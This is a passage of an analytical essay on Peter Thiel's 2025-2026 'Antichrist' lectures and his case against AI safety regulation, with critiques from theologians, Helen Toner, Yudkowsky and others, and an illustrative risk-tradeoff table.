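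Thiel has since developed the example. *Vance's Billionaire Mentor Predicts We Are 'Sleepwalking Into Armageddon'* (Buchanan, 2026) quotes lecture recordings that The Verge obtained, in which he says that governments have spent 25 years building an "incredible machinery" of tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions "under cover of relative peace and safety". He adds that fear of a third world war pushes people towards "peace at any price".

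The financial example is Thiel's best one. Financial rules spread across most of the world in a couple of decades, largely out of fear and without any parliament voting for a global government, and a person with modest savings cannot easily avoid them. But they are a long way from tyranny. The United States is their main enforcer, and Russia, Iran and North Korea put much effort into evading them. The example shows that fear can produce lasting international controls, which is a good reason to insist on expiry dates and court oversight, but it is not evidence that such controls grow into a totalitarian state.

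Another reason Thiel ranks tyranny above catastrophe is that nobody worries about it. He told Robinson that people discuss Armageddon in newspapers, but if someone mentions the Antichrist, they ask what planet that person is from. Effective altruists reason in much the same way when they prefer neglected problems to popular ones. But people also neglect dangers because they are unlikely, and scholars of existential risk have not neglected tyranny. Nick Bostrom co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which includes a chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan called "The Totalitarian Threat". Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government arising within a thousand years and lasting for a thousand more, and he thought moves towards world government were among the main things that would make it more likely.

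### "Peace and safety"

Thiel gives the Antichrist the slogan "peace and safety", which comes from 1 Thessalonians 5:3. In that verse, Paul warns that sudden destruction will come upon people while they are saying this. Thiel admits that there is "nothing wrong with peace and safety" as such, but argues that the phrase gives a ruler much more power when the alternative is the destruction of the world.

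The verse does not mention an Antichrist, a word that occurs in the Bible only in the letters of John. The "man of lawlessness" whom Christians later identified with the Antichrist appears in a different letter, 2 Thessalonians. On the usual reading, the people saying "peace and safety" are ordinary people who believe that all is well and will soon be proved wrong. Commentators often compare them with the false prophets in Jeremiah, who promised peace when there was none and told the people of Jerusalem that invasion was far off.

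Read this way, the verse suits Thiel's opponents better than Thiel. Safety advocates warn that destruction may come suddenly and that most people are too complacent to see it. Those who reassure the public that AI will be about as disruptive as the internet are closer to the people Paul had in mind.

Thiel's reading does have some basis. Some New Testament scholars think Paul's phrase echoes Roman propaganda, which credited the emperors with bringing peace and security to the world. If they are right, Paul was quoting an imperial boast, which is close to what Thiel needs. But the empire claimed it had already provided safety. It did not win obedience by predicting the end of the world, so even this reading leaves out the part of Thiel's theory that concerns fear.

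### The restrainer

In 2 Thessalonians, Paul says that something is holding back the man of lawlessness until the proper time. His Greek word is *katechon*, "that which restrains" or "he who restrains", and he does not say what it refers to. Early Christian writers often took it to be the Roman Empire. Thiel adds certain parts of the Catholic Church and the Austrian statesman Metternich, who tried to keep order in Europe after Napoleon.

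The idea's modern influence comes largely from Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who joined the Nazi Party in 1933 and defended Hitler's rule. Schmitt held that politics rests on the division between friends and enemies. A world at peace under one authority would have no enemies and therefore no politics, a prospect he dreaded. After the Second World War, he wrote that belief in a restrainer had given medieval Christian empires their purpose.

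Thiel learned about this side of Schmitt in the 1990s from Wolfgang Palaver, a Catholic theologian at the University of Innsbruck and, like Thiel, an admirer of Girard. Palaver had studied Schmitt to criticise him. In Girard's terms, a state that holds together by hating an enemy is still practising the old scapegoating, and Palaver thought Christians should reject it. Thiel accepted some of this criticism. He told Cowen that scapegoating works only when people don't understand what they are doing, so Schmitt had probably helped to stop it working by describing politics so frankly. But Thiel kept Schmitt's fear of a unified world, a fear that Palaver had warned his readers about.

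Thiel told Cowen that anti-communism was the katechon from 1949 to 1989. He described it as violent, "not really that Christian" and hard to justify morally, but said no country could have stopped communism alone. After communism fell, he said, the alliance that had formed to prevent world domination did not disband, and under the first President Bush it turned into a "new world order" of its own. Thiel concluded that "there's always a risk that the katechon becomes the Antichrist", and he told Robinson that the United States was a natural candidate for both roles.

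This makes the concept hard to use against anyone. Thiel noted that Greta Thunberg could say she is restraining climate change. Yudkowsky could say the same about superintelligence. Thiel would answer that the Antichrist may come to power by posing as a restrainer, but he has no test for telling a genuine restrainer from a false one in advance. His warning also covers both people who want a world state and people who build up military and police power to resist one. According to Know Your Meme, when Douthat asked whether the Antichrist would use the tools Thiel builds, Thiel said he obviously didn't think that was what he was doing. Thiel advised Cowen not to put too much weight on the idea.

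### The trade-off in numbers

Thiel's argument depends on disputed Bible verses, so it will not persuade many people, even within the church. Ben West, an effective altruist, therefore restated it without the religion on the movement's online forum. In West's version, Thiel argues that totalitarian governments often gain power by claiming that they must protect people from some greater threat. People can spot such governments early by looking for demands that humanity accept burdensome measures against a threat that is not very large. West's Thiel thinks AI safety fits this description. He
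 argues that AI will not transform the world that much and that governments will probably regulate it out of existence anyway, while the rules will deprive society of its one remaining source of growth. He concludes that people should accept somewhat more risk from new technologies in return for more growth.

West was explaining Thiel's views, not endorsing them. His version is fair, and it shows how heavily Thiel's argument depends on the threat being "not really very large". If the threat is large, we should expect honest people as well as aspiring tyrants to demand burdensome measures. The prediction that governments will regulate AI out of existence doesn't support his argument either. It might be a reason to think that AI will do little harm, but only because the rules Thiel opposes would have worked.

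Thiel's case then becomes a comparison of two risks. Suppose stricter rules make an AI catastrophe less likely and a lasting world tyranny more likely, and that the two outcomes never occur together. The figures below are invented to show how the comparison works.

| | AI catastrophe | Lasting tyranny | Either disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No strict rules | 10% | 2% | 12% |
| Strict rules with good safeguards | 7% | 4% | 11% |
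| Strict rules that rulers easily abuse | 7% | 7% | 14% |

With good safeguards, the rules cut the risk of catastrophe by three percentage points and raise the risk of tyranny by two, so they are worth having if the two disasters are equally bad. Thiel may think tyranny is worse, but the rules would do more harm than good only if it were more than one and a half times as bad as the catastrophe. If people had an even chance of overthrowing the tyranny one day, it might be only half as bad, and the case for the rules would be stronger. With poor safeguards, the rules raise the risk of tyranny by five points, and Thiel is right even if the two disasters are equally bad.

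The starting level of danger matters just as much. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is only 1%, rules that cut it by the same proportion reduce it by 0.3 points, which is far too little to justify adding two points to the chance of tyranny. So Thiel's conclusion follows if AI is not very dangerous, if the rules would not work, if they would make tyranny much more likely, or if tyranny is far worse than the catastrophe. Any one of these is enough if it is true to a sufficient degree, but he has not given a figure for any of them.

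Thiel might refuse to assign probabilities to these dangers. When a member of the Miami audience asked whether AI would destroy humanity, he answered that he was not a rationalist with a "p(doom)", slang for a person's estimate of that chance. He also told Robinson that probabilities mean little when there is only one world. But he said that people should be "way more worried about the Antichrist", which compares the two dangers even without numbers.

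The example also leaves out Thiel's 2018 worry that AI concentrates power. Rules that prevented that concentration would lower both risks, so there would be no trade-off. He still had the worry in Miami, where he wondered whether AI controlled by communist China would convince people that the party was God.

In his answer about "p(doom)", Thiel added that he was "much more worried about the humans trying to stop the AI", because a force powerful enough to stop AI would probably be powerful enough to destroy the world. But a court can stop a company from training a model without being able to destroy the world. The United States and Russia could already ruin most of civilisation with their nuclear weapons, and neither has stopped AI. Thiel's remark makes sense only for a worldwide ban like the one MIRI proposes, not for the modest rules that many safety advocates want.

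When Robinson asked him about trade, Thiel made a more useful suggestion. He did not want to end globalisation, which he thought hardly possible, and he accepted that countries might need treaties, but he said they should send negotiators who do not believe in free trade, because believers neglect the details. The same advice would work for AI, though Thiel has not drawn this conclusion. A government that feared both superintelligence and world tyranny could send someone who detested the idea of a treaty and would fight over every inspection and exit clause.

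### Toner's case for dynamism

Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, has made a secular argument that overlaps with Thiel's. Her 2025 essay "In search of a dynamist vision for safe superhuman AI" uses the writer Virginia Postrel's distinction between dynamists and stasists. Dynamists trust a society in which many people try things, criticise one another and learn from their mistakes. Stasists want someone to hold the future steady or steer it according to a plan. Toner thinks much AI safety thinking is partly stasist, especially proposals that would keep powerful AI in a few hands under close control.

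She still takes the danger from AI seriously and wants safety measures that leave room for experiment, and in this she differs from Thiel. A dynamist has a strong reason to worry about catastrophe, because trial and error works only if people survive the errors, and an equally strong reason to worry about a company or government that uses AI to put itself beyond criticism. On these grounds, one could favour requiring AI companies to publish their test results, because outsiders would learn more and nobody would gain the power to forbid research. One could also oppose a single international laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI.

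Toner's version keeps the most persuasive part of Thiel's argument, that safety measures can do lasting damage by concentrating power, but drops the claim that people who warn of catastrophe are preparing a tyranny. It also allows for degrees, unlike "Antichrist or Armageddon". The difficulty, as MIRI would point out, is that if a single mistake with superintelligence would kill everyone, no later attempt can correct it, and openness might only make the mistake come sooner.

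### From the internet to the Riemann hypothesis

AI's progress has tested Thiel's estimate of its importance sooner than he expected. In February 2024 he told Cowen that, from what people had told him, AI models would be able to solve all the problems of the US Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for schoolchildren, within three to five years. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the harder international contest. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unproven since 1859. Models now often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, whereas the internet of the late 1990s made knowledge easier to find but did not produce much of its own.

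The economic record fits Thiel's view better. In "The AI Boom's Two Engines", published in November 2026, the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, and he described the signs of productivity gains from AI as "debatable and not large". In the decade after 1995, by contrast, American productivity growth rose to nearly 3% a year, and economists credit computers and the internet with much of the increase. AI has yet to affect output as much as the technology to which Thiel compared it. That may change, since computers also spread for many years before they visibly raised productivity. But the figures do not yet support inferring from the mathematics that stagnation is over.

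According to a published summary of his September 2026 interview with Mathias Döpfner, head of the German publisher Axel Springer, Thiel had partly changed his mind about stagnation but still thought that progress in the world of atoms had slowed since the 1970s. He is not reported to have withdrawn the comparison with the internet or offered a larger one.

Thiel still gives much the same advice as he did in 2007. Seyfferth (2026), in *Peter Thiel lehnt jede KI-Pause ab*, reports that he rejects any pause in AI development and wants it to go as fast as possible. According to Tuddenham, Thiel was still describing AI regulation in the Nashville lectures as a step towards a "one world government". Faster progress in AI strengthens the claim that a slowdown would sacrifice a great deal of growth, but it also undermines his main reason for thinking that the danger is modest, which was that AI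 would be about as big as the internet.

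## The San Francisco lectures of 2025

Thiel had already made his argument in public, under questioning from Cowen, Robinson and Douthat. In the autumn of 2025 he set it out at greater length, and attached names to it, for a paying audience that was not supposed to repeat what it heard. He spoke on four evenings at the Commonwealth Club, a public-affairs forum on the San Francisco waterfront. *Peter Thiel's Antichrist lectures* (Colsy, 2026) gives the dates as 16, 23 and 30 September and 6 October, while the organisers' event page, ACTS 17 Collective's *The Antichrist*, gives 15, 22 and 29 September and 6 October. The event page is almost certainly right, because it describes the evenings as Mondays, and all four of its dates were Mondays.

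### The audience and the leak

The host was a small Christian nonprofit whose name stands for Acknowledging Christ in Technology and Society and also refers to the chapter of Acts in which Paul preaches to the intellectuals of Athens. Religion News Service's *Silicon Valley's Christ-curious moment* reports that Michelle Stephens, who runs the nonprofit with a friend, is married to a partner at Thiel's Founders Fund, and that Thiel spoke at its first event in May 2024. Stephens wants to reach people with "significant money, fame, and power", many of whom, she says, believe that what they are building is "the savior". She worries that technologists will worship their own machines, whereas Thiel came to warn them about people who want to stop the machines.

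Tickets for all four evenings cost $200, according to Jay Michaelson, a critic of the lectures. Each evening, Thiel lectured for an hour, then took questions from Peter Robinson and the audience. On the first night, protesters dressed as devils crowded the pavement, and Gizmodo reported that a local artist had brought a painting of Thiel as a devil on Donald Trump's back. Inside, Paul Taylor, a former pastor, at first thought he was at a technology networking event. He told Religion News Service he found it remarkable that faith was "the surface-level conversation in the room".

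The secrecy lasted three days, until Kiran Kulkarni, a software developer, published his notes on the first lecture on 18 September. Stephens told him on X that she was revoking his ticket without a refund. Giatti (2025) reports this in *ACTS 17 Collective pulls attendee's ticket for Peter Thiel's 'Antichrist' lecture series*, but cautions that nobody had confirmed the notes. Recordings of the lectures are better evidence. The Washington Post published extracts from them on 10 October, and The Guardian, Reuters, Reason and The Nerd Reich also obtained recordings or transcripts. These may all have come from the same person, but several newsrooms checked the words against the audio, and Thiel's spokesman explained one of the remarks without denying it.

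Thiel probably expected that keeping the lectures off the record would draw attention to them. Clarke (2025), in *Tech billionaire Thiel claims regulators are the 'antichrist'*, quotes him telling one audience that doing so is "a pretty good marketing shtick if you want everybody to hear about something".

### The four evenings

Thiel began the series by calling himself "a small-o orthodox Christian" and a "humble classical liberal", and said his fear of the Antichrist was his only departure from liberal orthodoxy. According to Kulkarni's notes, he went through the usual list of modern dangers, including AI, engineered diseases and nuclear war, and said that a complete list would add the Antichrist in the form of a one-world government. He then argued, as he had to Robinson and Douthat, that the Antichrist would win power by talking constantly about Armageddon. Reason reports that he supported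 this by citing Matthew 24:6, in which Jesus tells his disciples that they will hear of wars and rumours of wars but should not be alarmed, because the end has not yet come. The verse fits Thiel's complaint about alarm better than the "peace and safety" verse does, but it doesn't mention a ruler who benefits from the alarm.

His most quoted remark also comes from the first evening, and Gizmodo quotes it in full from the Post's recordings. Thiel said that two or three hundred years ago the Antichrist would have been "a Dr. Strangelove" (the nuclear strategist in Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film), a scientist who did "evil crazy science". "In the 21st century," he said, "the Antichrist is a Luddite who wants to stop all science." He gave as examples "someone like Greta or Eliezer."

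In the second lecture, on 22 September, Thiel drew on Thomas Hobbes, who argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people who fear violent death will hand their power to a sovereign strong enough to keep the peace. Thiel predicted that the Antichrist would use a reformed government of this kind "to take over the world". But Hobbes did not think the misery that drives individuals to submit arises between states. He wrote that kings live in a permanent posture of war with one another, yet their subjects can still work and prosper. Thiel needs a reason why nuclear weapons or AI would change this. Bostrom's paper on the vulnerable world gives one, and Thiel attacked Bostrom in the same lecture.

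In the third lecture, Thiel described the "incredible machinery" of financial rules and sanctions as a sign of an "Antichrist-like system". He complained that "it's become quite difficult to hide one's money" and that American citizens cannot escape American tax anywhere in the world. He connected this with the passage in Revelation in which nobody can buy or sell without the mark of the beast. The comparison works best for sanctions, which can shut a person out of banking without a trial. It is weak for taxes, because a government can know what someone owns without stopping them from trading.

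Probably on the same evening, he asked how one man could take over the world in a single lifetime. The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘*, a hostile commentary with long extracts from the transcripts, reports his answer that the Antichrist must be fast. Jesus and Alexander the Great both died at about 33. Thiel added that the Buddha reached enlightenment at 33 and that Frodo was the same age when he inherited the ring in Tolkien's novel. He suggested that the American constitution might have set a minimum age of 35 for presidents as an "anti-Antichrist measure". He also said that he did not want to be too literal and that in a society run by the old "maybe" 66 was the new 33, an allowance that leaves the theory excluding hardly anyone.

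Reason reports that in the last lecture Thiel refused to offer a "systematic formula" for resisting the Antichrist and told his listeners that the choices were theirs to make. He called San Francisco "godless" and "liberal" but had some hope for it because it had become a centre of power that would never fully align with Washington. He closed by suggesting that whatever his hosts were doing there was perhaps more important than all other Christian work in the world combined. Stephens disagreed, telling Religion News Service, "No one's work for the Lord is more important than another."

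### Antichrist, type and legionnaire

In these lectures, Thiel describes the Antichrist as one person who comes to rule the world. When someone at the first lecture asked whether the Antichrist might be an institution, Thiel reportedly said that he "can only be understood as an individual" because humanity can now destroy itself. That reason doesn't support the conclusion, since governments hold nearly all the nuclear weapons. Thiel had said elsewhere that the Antichrist might be an ideology or a system.

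Thiel did not say who the Antichrist was. He told the audience that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping lacked the charisma, according to Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist* (2025), a summary of the Post's story. The Guardian reported that he joked that Marc Andreessen could not be the Antichrist, because the Antichrist is popular. Andreessen, a venture capitalist, had named existential risk among the enemies of progress in a 2023 manifesto. Thiel also said he would listen to any liberal who sincerely argued that Trump was the Antichrist. His spokesman told the Post that Thiel did not believe this and knew that Trump's critics could not make the case.

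"Someone like Greta or Eliezer" describes a type. Christian writers have long distinguished the Antichrist from lesser figures who resemble him, and the first letter of John says that there are already "many antichrists". By Thiel's tests, Yudkowsky could be at most one of these lesser figures. He was 46, had never held office, and was popular mainly with people who read long arguments about AI. Thunberg was 22 and far better known, but she was a climate activist with no government or fortune behind her, and she was also far from ruling the world. If speed matters as much as Thiel said, a technology founder who goes from an idea to a billion users in a few years fits the description much better than either.

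Thiel made a different accusation in the second lecture. He spoke of "the legionnaires of the Antichrist", gave Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Thunberg as examples, and said that they "argue for world government to stop science". The term describes them as followers of the Antichrist, who need not resemble him. Thiel is not reported to have said that the three know whom they are serving, and his wider argument does not require it, because he thinks that sincere people who frighten the public will make it easier for somebody else to take power. On that view, Yudkowsky could be serving the Antichrist even if he is honest and right about the danger.

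So the label is little evidence of anyone's motives. But the positions of the three people Thiel calls legionnaires are on record, and he misstates each in a different way. Bostrom discusses world government as a way to let science continue. Yudkowsky wants an international ban on only one technology, and in their 2025 book he and Soares suggest making humans more intelligent, which someone who wanted to stop all science would be unlikely to propose. Thunberg has mocked "fairy tales of eternal economic growth", so Thiel can fairly call her an opponent on growth, but she does not oppose research, and in 2019 she told the United States Congress to listen to the scientists.

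By 2025, Bostrom was the least suitable target for Thiel's accusation. In *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Thiel had already called Bostrom the Antichrist on several occasions, "seemingly without irony". Mowshowitz was responding to excitement over an interview in which Bostrom worried that fear of AI might grow until people never built it, which he thought would be a tragedy. Some listeners wrongly announced that he had repented. He still took the risk of AI seriously, but he was publicly worrying about the outcome that Thiel later accused him of seeking.

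### Gates, Musk and the Giving Pledge

Thiel's remarks about Bill Gates are part of his case against effective altruism, because he had told Robinson that the Antichrist would probably present himself as a great philanthropist, and Gates is the obvious living example of one. Thiel called Gates a "very, very awful person" but not "remotely able to be the Antichrist". He said the two had speed in common, since Gates became a billionaire at 31. According to The Nerd Reich, Thiel worried that his listeners were losing interest and then gave one of them $200, the price of a ticket.

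Thiel also said that he had recently urged Elon Musk to withdraw from the Giving Pledge, Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported from transcripts and audio. The pledge, which Bill Gates co-founded and Musk signed in 2012, is a promise by very rich people to give most of their wealth to charity during their lives or in their wills. Thiel said he warned Musk that his fortune would go "to left-wing nonprofits that will be chosen by Bill Gates". Thiel had used actuarial tables to look up Musk's chance of dying within a year, and worked out that staying in the pledge was equivalent to giving Gates $1.4 billion.

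The arithmetic is reasonable. Reuters put Musk's fortune at $486 billion, so the pledge would cover at least $243 billion. Multiplying that by a 0.6% chance of death gives about $1.4 billion, and 0.6% is not far from the yearly risk for an American man in his mid-fifties. But Thiel was wrong about who would receive the money. Signatories choose their own causes, and the pledge is a moral commitment with no legal force. If Musk died, his will would determine where his money went, and Gates would get to choose only if Musk had arranged for that.

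Thiel recalled Musk asking, "What am I supposed to do—give it to my children?", followed by the remark that it would be "much worse to give it to Bill Gates". *Peter Thiel says he warned Elon Musk to ditch donating* (Coacci, 2025) attributes both lines to Musk, but the second makes more sense as Thiel's answer. Thiel said that Musk took the point seriously. According to Fortune (2026), Thiel also told an interviewer that he had "gently encouraged" other signatories to "unsign" the pledge. Few of the world's more than 3,400 billionaires were joining anyway, with four signing in 2024 and 14 in 2025.

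Thiel's quarrel with Gates reflects his belief that large private fortunes could help hold back the Antichrist, provided that taxes and sanctions do not take them first. On this view, a billionaire who gives everything away removes one obstacle to a world state and strengthens whichever institutions receive the money. Critics on the left have long made a related complaint, that the Gates Foundation has too much influence over global health and answers to no voters, but they would say the same about a fortune that stays with its owner. Gates plans to give away nearly all his money and close his foundation by 2045. Musk has a larger fortune and owns a rocket company and a social network, so the worry about one man gaining power very quickly applies more to him than to Gates.

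The argument also applies to effective altruism only indirectly. Signers of the Giving Pledge promise to give money away but do not have to show that it does any good, which is what effective altruists care about most. Several of the movement's biggest donors did sign it, including Dustin Moskovitz in 2010 and Sam Bankman-Fried in 2022. An effective altruist could agree with Thiel that much large-scale philanthropy is wasteful or political and conclude that donors should choose better charities, whereas Thiel concludes that the money is safer with the donors.

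### "Voyages to the End of the World"

Thiel and Sam Wolfe also published a more literary version of the argument, *Voyages to the End of the World*, in the November 2025 issue of First Things, a conservative American religious journal. The essay follows the Antichrist through four works of fiction. In *Corrupting the Katechon*, the theologian Douglas Farrow says it was the journal's second most popular article of the year, though he does not admire it.

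The essay explains what Thiel meant by moving from Dr Strangelove to the Luddite. It begins with Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1626), in which European sailors discover Bensalem, an island whose scientists can cure diseases, build submarines and control nature. Thiel and Wolfe think Bacon hid a second story in the book, in which Joabin, a learned merchant who explains the island's customs to the narrator, is secretly its ruler and the Antichrist. Their clues include the name Bensalem, which they translate as "son of peace" or "son of safety", and Joabin's Jewish descent, which matches an old legend about the Antichrist. In their reading, Bacon's Antichrist would conquer the world by giving people the benefits of science. Jonathan Swift replied a century later in *Gulliver's Travels*, where the scientists are either useless or cruel.

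Thiel and Wolfe put the turning point at Los Alamos. The atomic bomb ended the belief that science would bring peace and safety, so anyone seeking power over the world now had to offer protection from science. Their example is *Watchmen*, Alan Moore's 1980s comic. Adrian Veidt, a billionaire, kills millions of New Yorkers in a fake alien attack, and the United States and the Soviet Union form a world government to defend the planet.

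The story supports Thiel's argument less than he and Wolfe suggest. Veidt's alien is fake, but the nuclear war he wants to prevent is a real danger in the comic, and his crime appears to prevent it. Moore leaves readers to decide whether they would expose him and risk the war. A safety advocate could accept the comparison and answthat proposing inspections requires neither inventing a threat nor killing anyone. Thiel and Wolfe recognize this problem and try to answer it with *One Piece*, a Japanese comic by Eiichiro Oda that has been running since 1997. In it, a government that has ruled the seas for eight hundred years suppresses old technology and orders the execution of the scientist who reveals it. They present it as a picture of what Veidt's peace would be like after a few centuries.

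It vividly depicts permanent tyranny, but a novelist decides how his world turns out, so it is not evidence of how likely a real treaty is to end that way. The essay ends with the question "Antichrist or Armageddon?" and the answer "Neither". It says Christians should hope for "new miracles, new technologies, and strange new possibilities". This is the third way Thiel had been looking for in his interviews, and it is no more detailed here than in the lectures.

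The essay differs in tone from the lectures. It mentions AI only in passing, as one of several modern fears, and does not mention Yudkowsky, Bostrom or Thunberg. It lists some of the people whom earlier writers took for the Antichrist, including Napoleon, several popes and Franklin Roosevelt. It also observes that pamphleteers used the figure "to attack their enemies", which Thiel himself had done a few weeks earlier.

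### The replies

Yudkowsky, an atheist from an Orthodox Jewish family, answered the Post by politely deferring to the churches. He said he understood that authorities from several denominations had found that Thiel's identification of the Antichrist with proposals to regulate AI was not "compatible with conventional Christian belief". This is a good joke, and it undermines Thiel's claim to be an orthodox Christian, but it doesn't answer the political charge. Yudkowsky had already been open about what he wanted. In an article for The Atlantic around the time of the lectures, quoted by Gizmodo, he urged humanity to "put a simple stop to the race for superintelligence by international treaty", arguing that present methods do not give anyone enough control over how a clever AI turns out. Thiel's reported remarks don't address that argument. The summaries of the Post's story include no response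 from Bostrom or Thunberg.

Sam Havelock, a former Navy SEAL who runs a media company, argued for AI safeguards in a comment on Lonsdale's published defence of the lectures. "I am not a hater of AGI or Technology, nor a luddite," he wrote, and he asked why "guardrails and accountability" should count as unholy. Havelock had served in places with no working government, which he described as the nearest thing to hell on earth that he knew. Thiel gives little weight to that experience when he compares Antichrist and Armageddon. Havelock also thought that a superhuman machine fitted the false god of Revelation rather well, which shows how easily the same imagery can support the case for safeguards.

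Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir with Thiel and is Jewish, defends the lectures as a way of thinking. He cites Thiel's early bets on Facebook and Trump as reasons to keep an open mind. He borrows Kant's idea that people need concepts to make sense of what they see, and compares the Antichrist to a player's first rough theory of a complicated game, which may be wrong but improves with play. This is a sensible account of learning, but a player finds out quickly when a strategy loses, and Thiel has not said what events would show that his theory of the Antichrist was mistaken. Lonsdale also does not mention Thiel's remarks about Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Thunberg, which a model of how tyranny arises does not need.

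Reason's article was the most sympathetic account from outside Thiel's circle. It treats the Antichrist as a religious name for a familiar libertarian fear, and compares the lectures with *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), in which the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the American government grew during wars and depressions and never fully shrank back afterward. Higgs gives Thiel better support than the prophecies do, because he worked from the historical record. His evidence suggests that emergency powers over AI would outlast the emergency, which is a reason to limit them by law. It does not show that those powers would merge into a world state, since Higgs was writing about one country.

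Reason also noted remarks that fit poorly with libertarianism. Thiel dismissed "lame libertarian abstractions" and spoke warmly of the anti-communism of the Cold War, when "you could do some pretty bad stuff because the communists were so much worse". He praised the CIA of that era for acting as a "rogue thing" outside the State Department. He condemns safety advocates for the same reasoning, in which a terrible danger justifies powers that people would otherwise refuse and that officials use in secret. Thiel might say that communism really was that dangerous, but Yudkowsky says the same about superintelligence, so they would have to compare the evidence for each danger.

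Other critics found the lectures neither new nor coherent. Bradley Onishi, a scholar of religion, told Religion News Service that for all Thiel's unorthodox Christianity, "he's basically got the same Antichrist as Billy Graham", the American evangelist. Preachers in that tradition had cast the United Nations and the European Common Market as the Antichrist, and neither became a world tyranny. The Nerd Reich objected that Thiel described Silicon Valley at some points as building the Antichrist's machinery and at others as the best hope of resisting him. Both claims can be true, since Thiel admits that governments partly co-opted PayPal, but together they make it hard for listeners who work in technology to know what to do.

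The Reverend Kevin Deal, an Episcopal priest in San Francisco, called the lectures "antithetical" to the Gospel. Girard's theory of the scapegoat provides the best reason to agree with Deal. Thiel told a room of wealthy and influential people that three living writers and campaigners were serving the Antichrist, though he did not call for anyone to harm them. Christians do not negotiate with the Antichrist, so a listener who believed Thiel would have no reason to ask whether Yudkowsky might be right about AI.

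## The quarrel with Pope Leo and the lectures of 2026

In San Francisco, Thiel named individual writers and campaigners as servants of the Antichrist. During 2026 he lectured in Paris, Rome and Nashville and extended his attacks to larger opponents, the Democratic Party and the Catholic Church, whose first American pope, Leo XIV, took office in May 2025. Neither institution has adopted Yudkowsky's view that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, so Thiel's accusation had less to do with existential risk as it widened.

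### From Paris to Rome

Thiel gave a closed-door talk in Paris in late January. Lichtenberg (2026), citing Le Monde and Politico, wrote in Fortune that Thiel had begun to connect the Antichrist with what he called the "end of modernity". Greta Thunberg was still his main example of the forces pushing the West towards a final crisis. But by mid-March, according to The Advocate, he had also called Leo "a woke American pope". Leo's letter on AI did not come out until May, so it cannot have started the quarrel.

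The Rome series began on Sunday 15 March, a few blocks from the Vatican. *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome* (Bove, 2026) cites the Associated Press in naming two organisers: the Vincenzo Gioberti Cultural Association, which has ties to the Italian far right, and the Cluny Institute, based at the Catholic University of America in Washington. The university told CNN that it was "not sponsoring or hosting" any event with Thiel in Rome, and that Cluny was an independent project.

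The Angelicum, formally the Pontifical University of St Thomas Aquinas, also distanced itself from Thiel, as Chua-Eoan (2026) noted in a Bloomberg column. Leo earned his doctorate in canon law there, so any link with the lectures might have looked like papal approval. The universities denied hosting Thiel, but their denials did not address his arguments.

Individual priests did answer him. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who has advised two popes on technology, published an essay in the French journal Le Grand Continent the day before the first lecture. The title describes Thiel's outlook as an "American heresy" and includes the question of whether he should burn at the stake. A blogger who summarised the essay could not tell whether the question was a joke (Patheos, *Peter Thiel's Political & Theological Vision*, 2026). Benanti also compared the plan for Rome to a "theological regime change",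 according to e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (2026).

Benanti argues that Thiel is "above all a political theologian" who takes Western values such as individuality, technological progress and competition to an extreme. Thiel later quoted the charge as "heresy against the liberal consensus", a political accusation he might not object to. But if Benanti is right, much of the danger would come from ideas the West already prizes, so Thiel is not simply defending the West against its enemies.

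Avvenire, a newspaper owned by the Italian bishops, went further and claimed that Thiel wanted a "superplutocracy" to replace democracy and guard humanity against the Antichrist. Thiel's reported lectures don't contain such a programme, and in San Francisco he refused to give his listeners a formula for resisting the Antichrist. Avvenire had better grounds for its complaint that his description of the Antichrist fits anyone who places limits on progress.

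Thiel had supporters in Rome too. The Gioberti association praised his "courage and intellectual liberty" in discussing the forces that it believed were destroying what remains of the West. The Italian analyst Francesco Sisci was less enthusiastic. He expected the Vatican to keep its distance, but he thought Thiel had come to present his ideas at the Church's headquarters, unlike Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser who had tried to bring down Pope Francis.

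### An unjust peace

Antonio Spadaro, a Jesuit who edited La Civiltà Cattolica for twelve years, writes in *Peter Thiel in Rome* (2026) that Thiel divided Christianity in two. Thiel put the emperor Constantine, the old Latin Mass, political order and settled wealth on the side of the katechon, the force that restrains the Antichrist. Mother Teresa, non-violence and liberation theology, a Catholic movement that reads the Gospel as a demand for justice for the poor, represented the other side, which he called "hyper-Christianity". Spadaro calls the scheme elegant but rigid, and thinks Thiel chose the categories to suit a conclusion he had already reached.

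Thiel also gave his Roman audience a forecast. He assigned a low probability to global war, a higher one, though still under half, to a just peace, and more than half to an "unjust peace", in which people accept a bad settlement for the sake of security. This fear is milder than the totalitarian world state he described in interviews, and more plausible, because wars often end in settlements that reward the aggressor. The forecast also departs from his 2024 remark to Peter Robinson that probabilities mean little if there is only one world.

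Spadaro disputes the numbers but accepts that talk of peace can hide injustice. The forecast is also weak because it ranks the futures by likelihood without considering how bad each would be. An unjust peace could be ten times as likely as a world war and still be the smaller danger if the war would kill billions and later generations could correct the injustice.

Spadaro's main objection is that Thiel's remedies would worsen the dangers he describes. Thiel wants faster technology, fewer rules and competition among the great powers, and Spadaro argues that the global risks Thiel himself acknowledges are harder to manage in a divided world. Thiel could answer that rival powers at least prevent one another from ruling everyone, but rivalry doesn't protect against a technology that would be dangerous in anybody's hands, and Thiel accepts that such technologies may exist.

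Spadaro seems to misread Thiel when he writes that Thiel identifies the katechon with bureaucracy and regulation because they hold back development. Thiel usually complains that regulators serve the Antichrist, not that they restrain him, and Spadaro himself lists Constantine and political order among the restraining forces.

### *Magnifica Humanitas*

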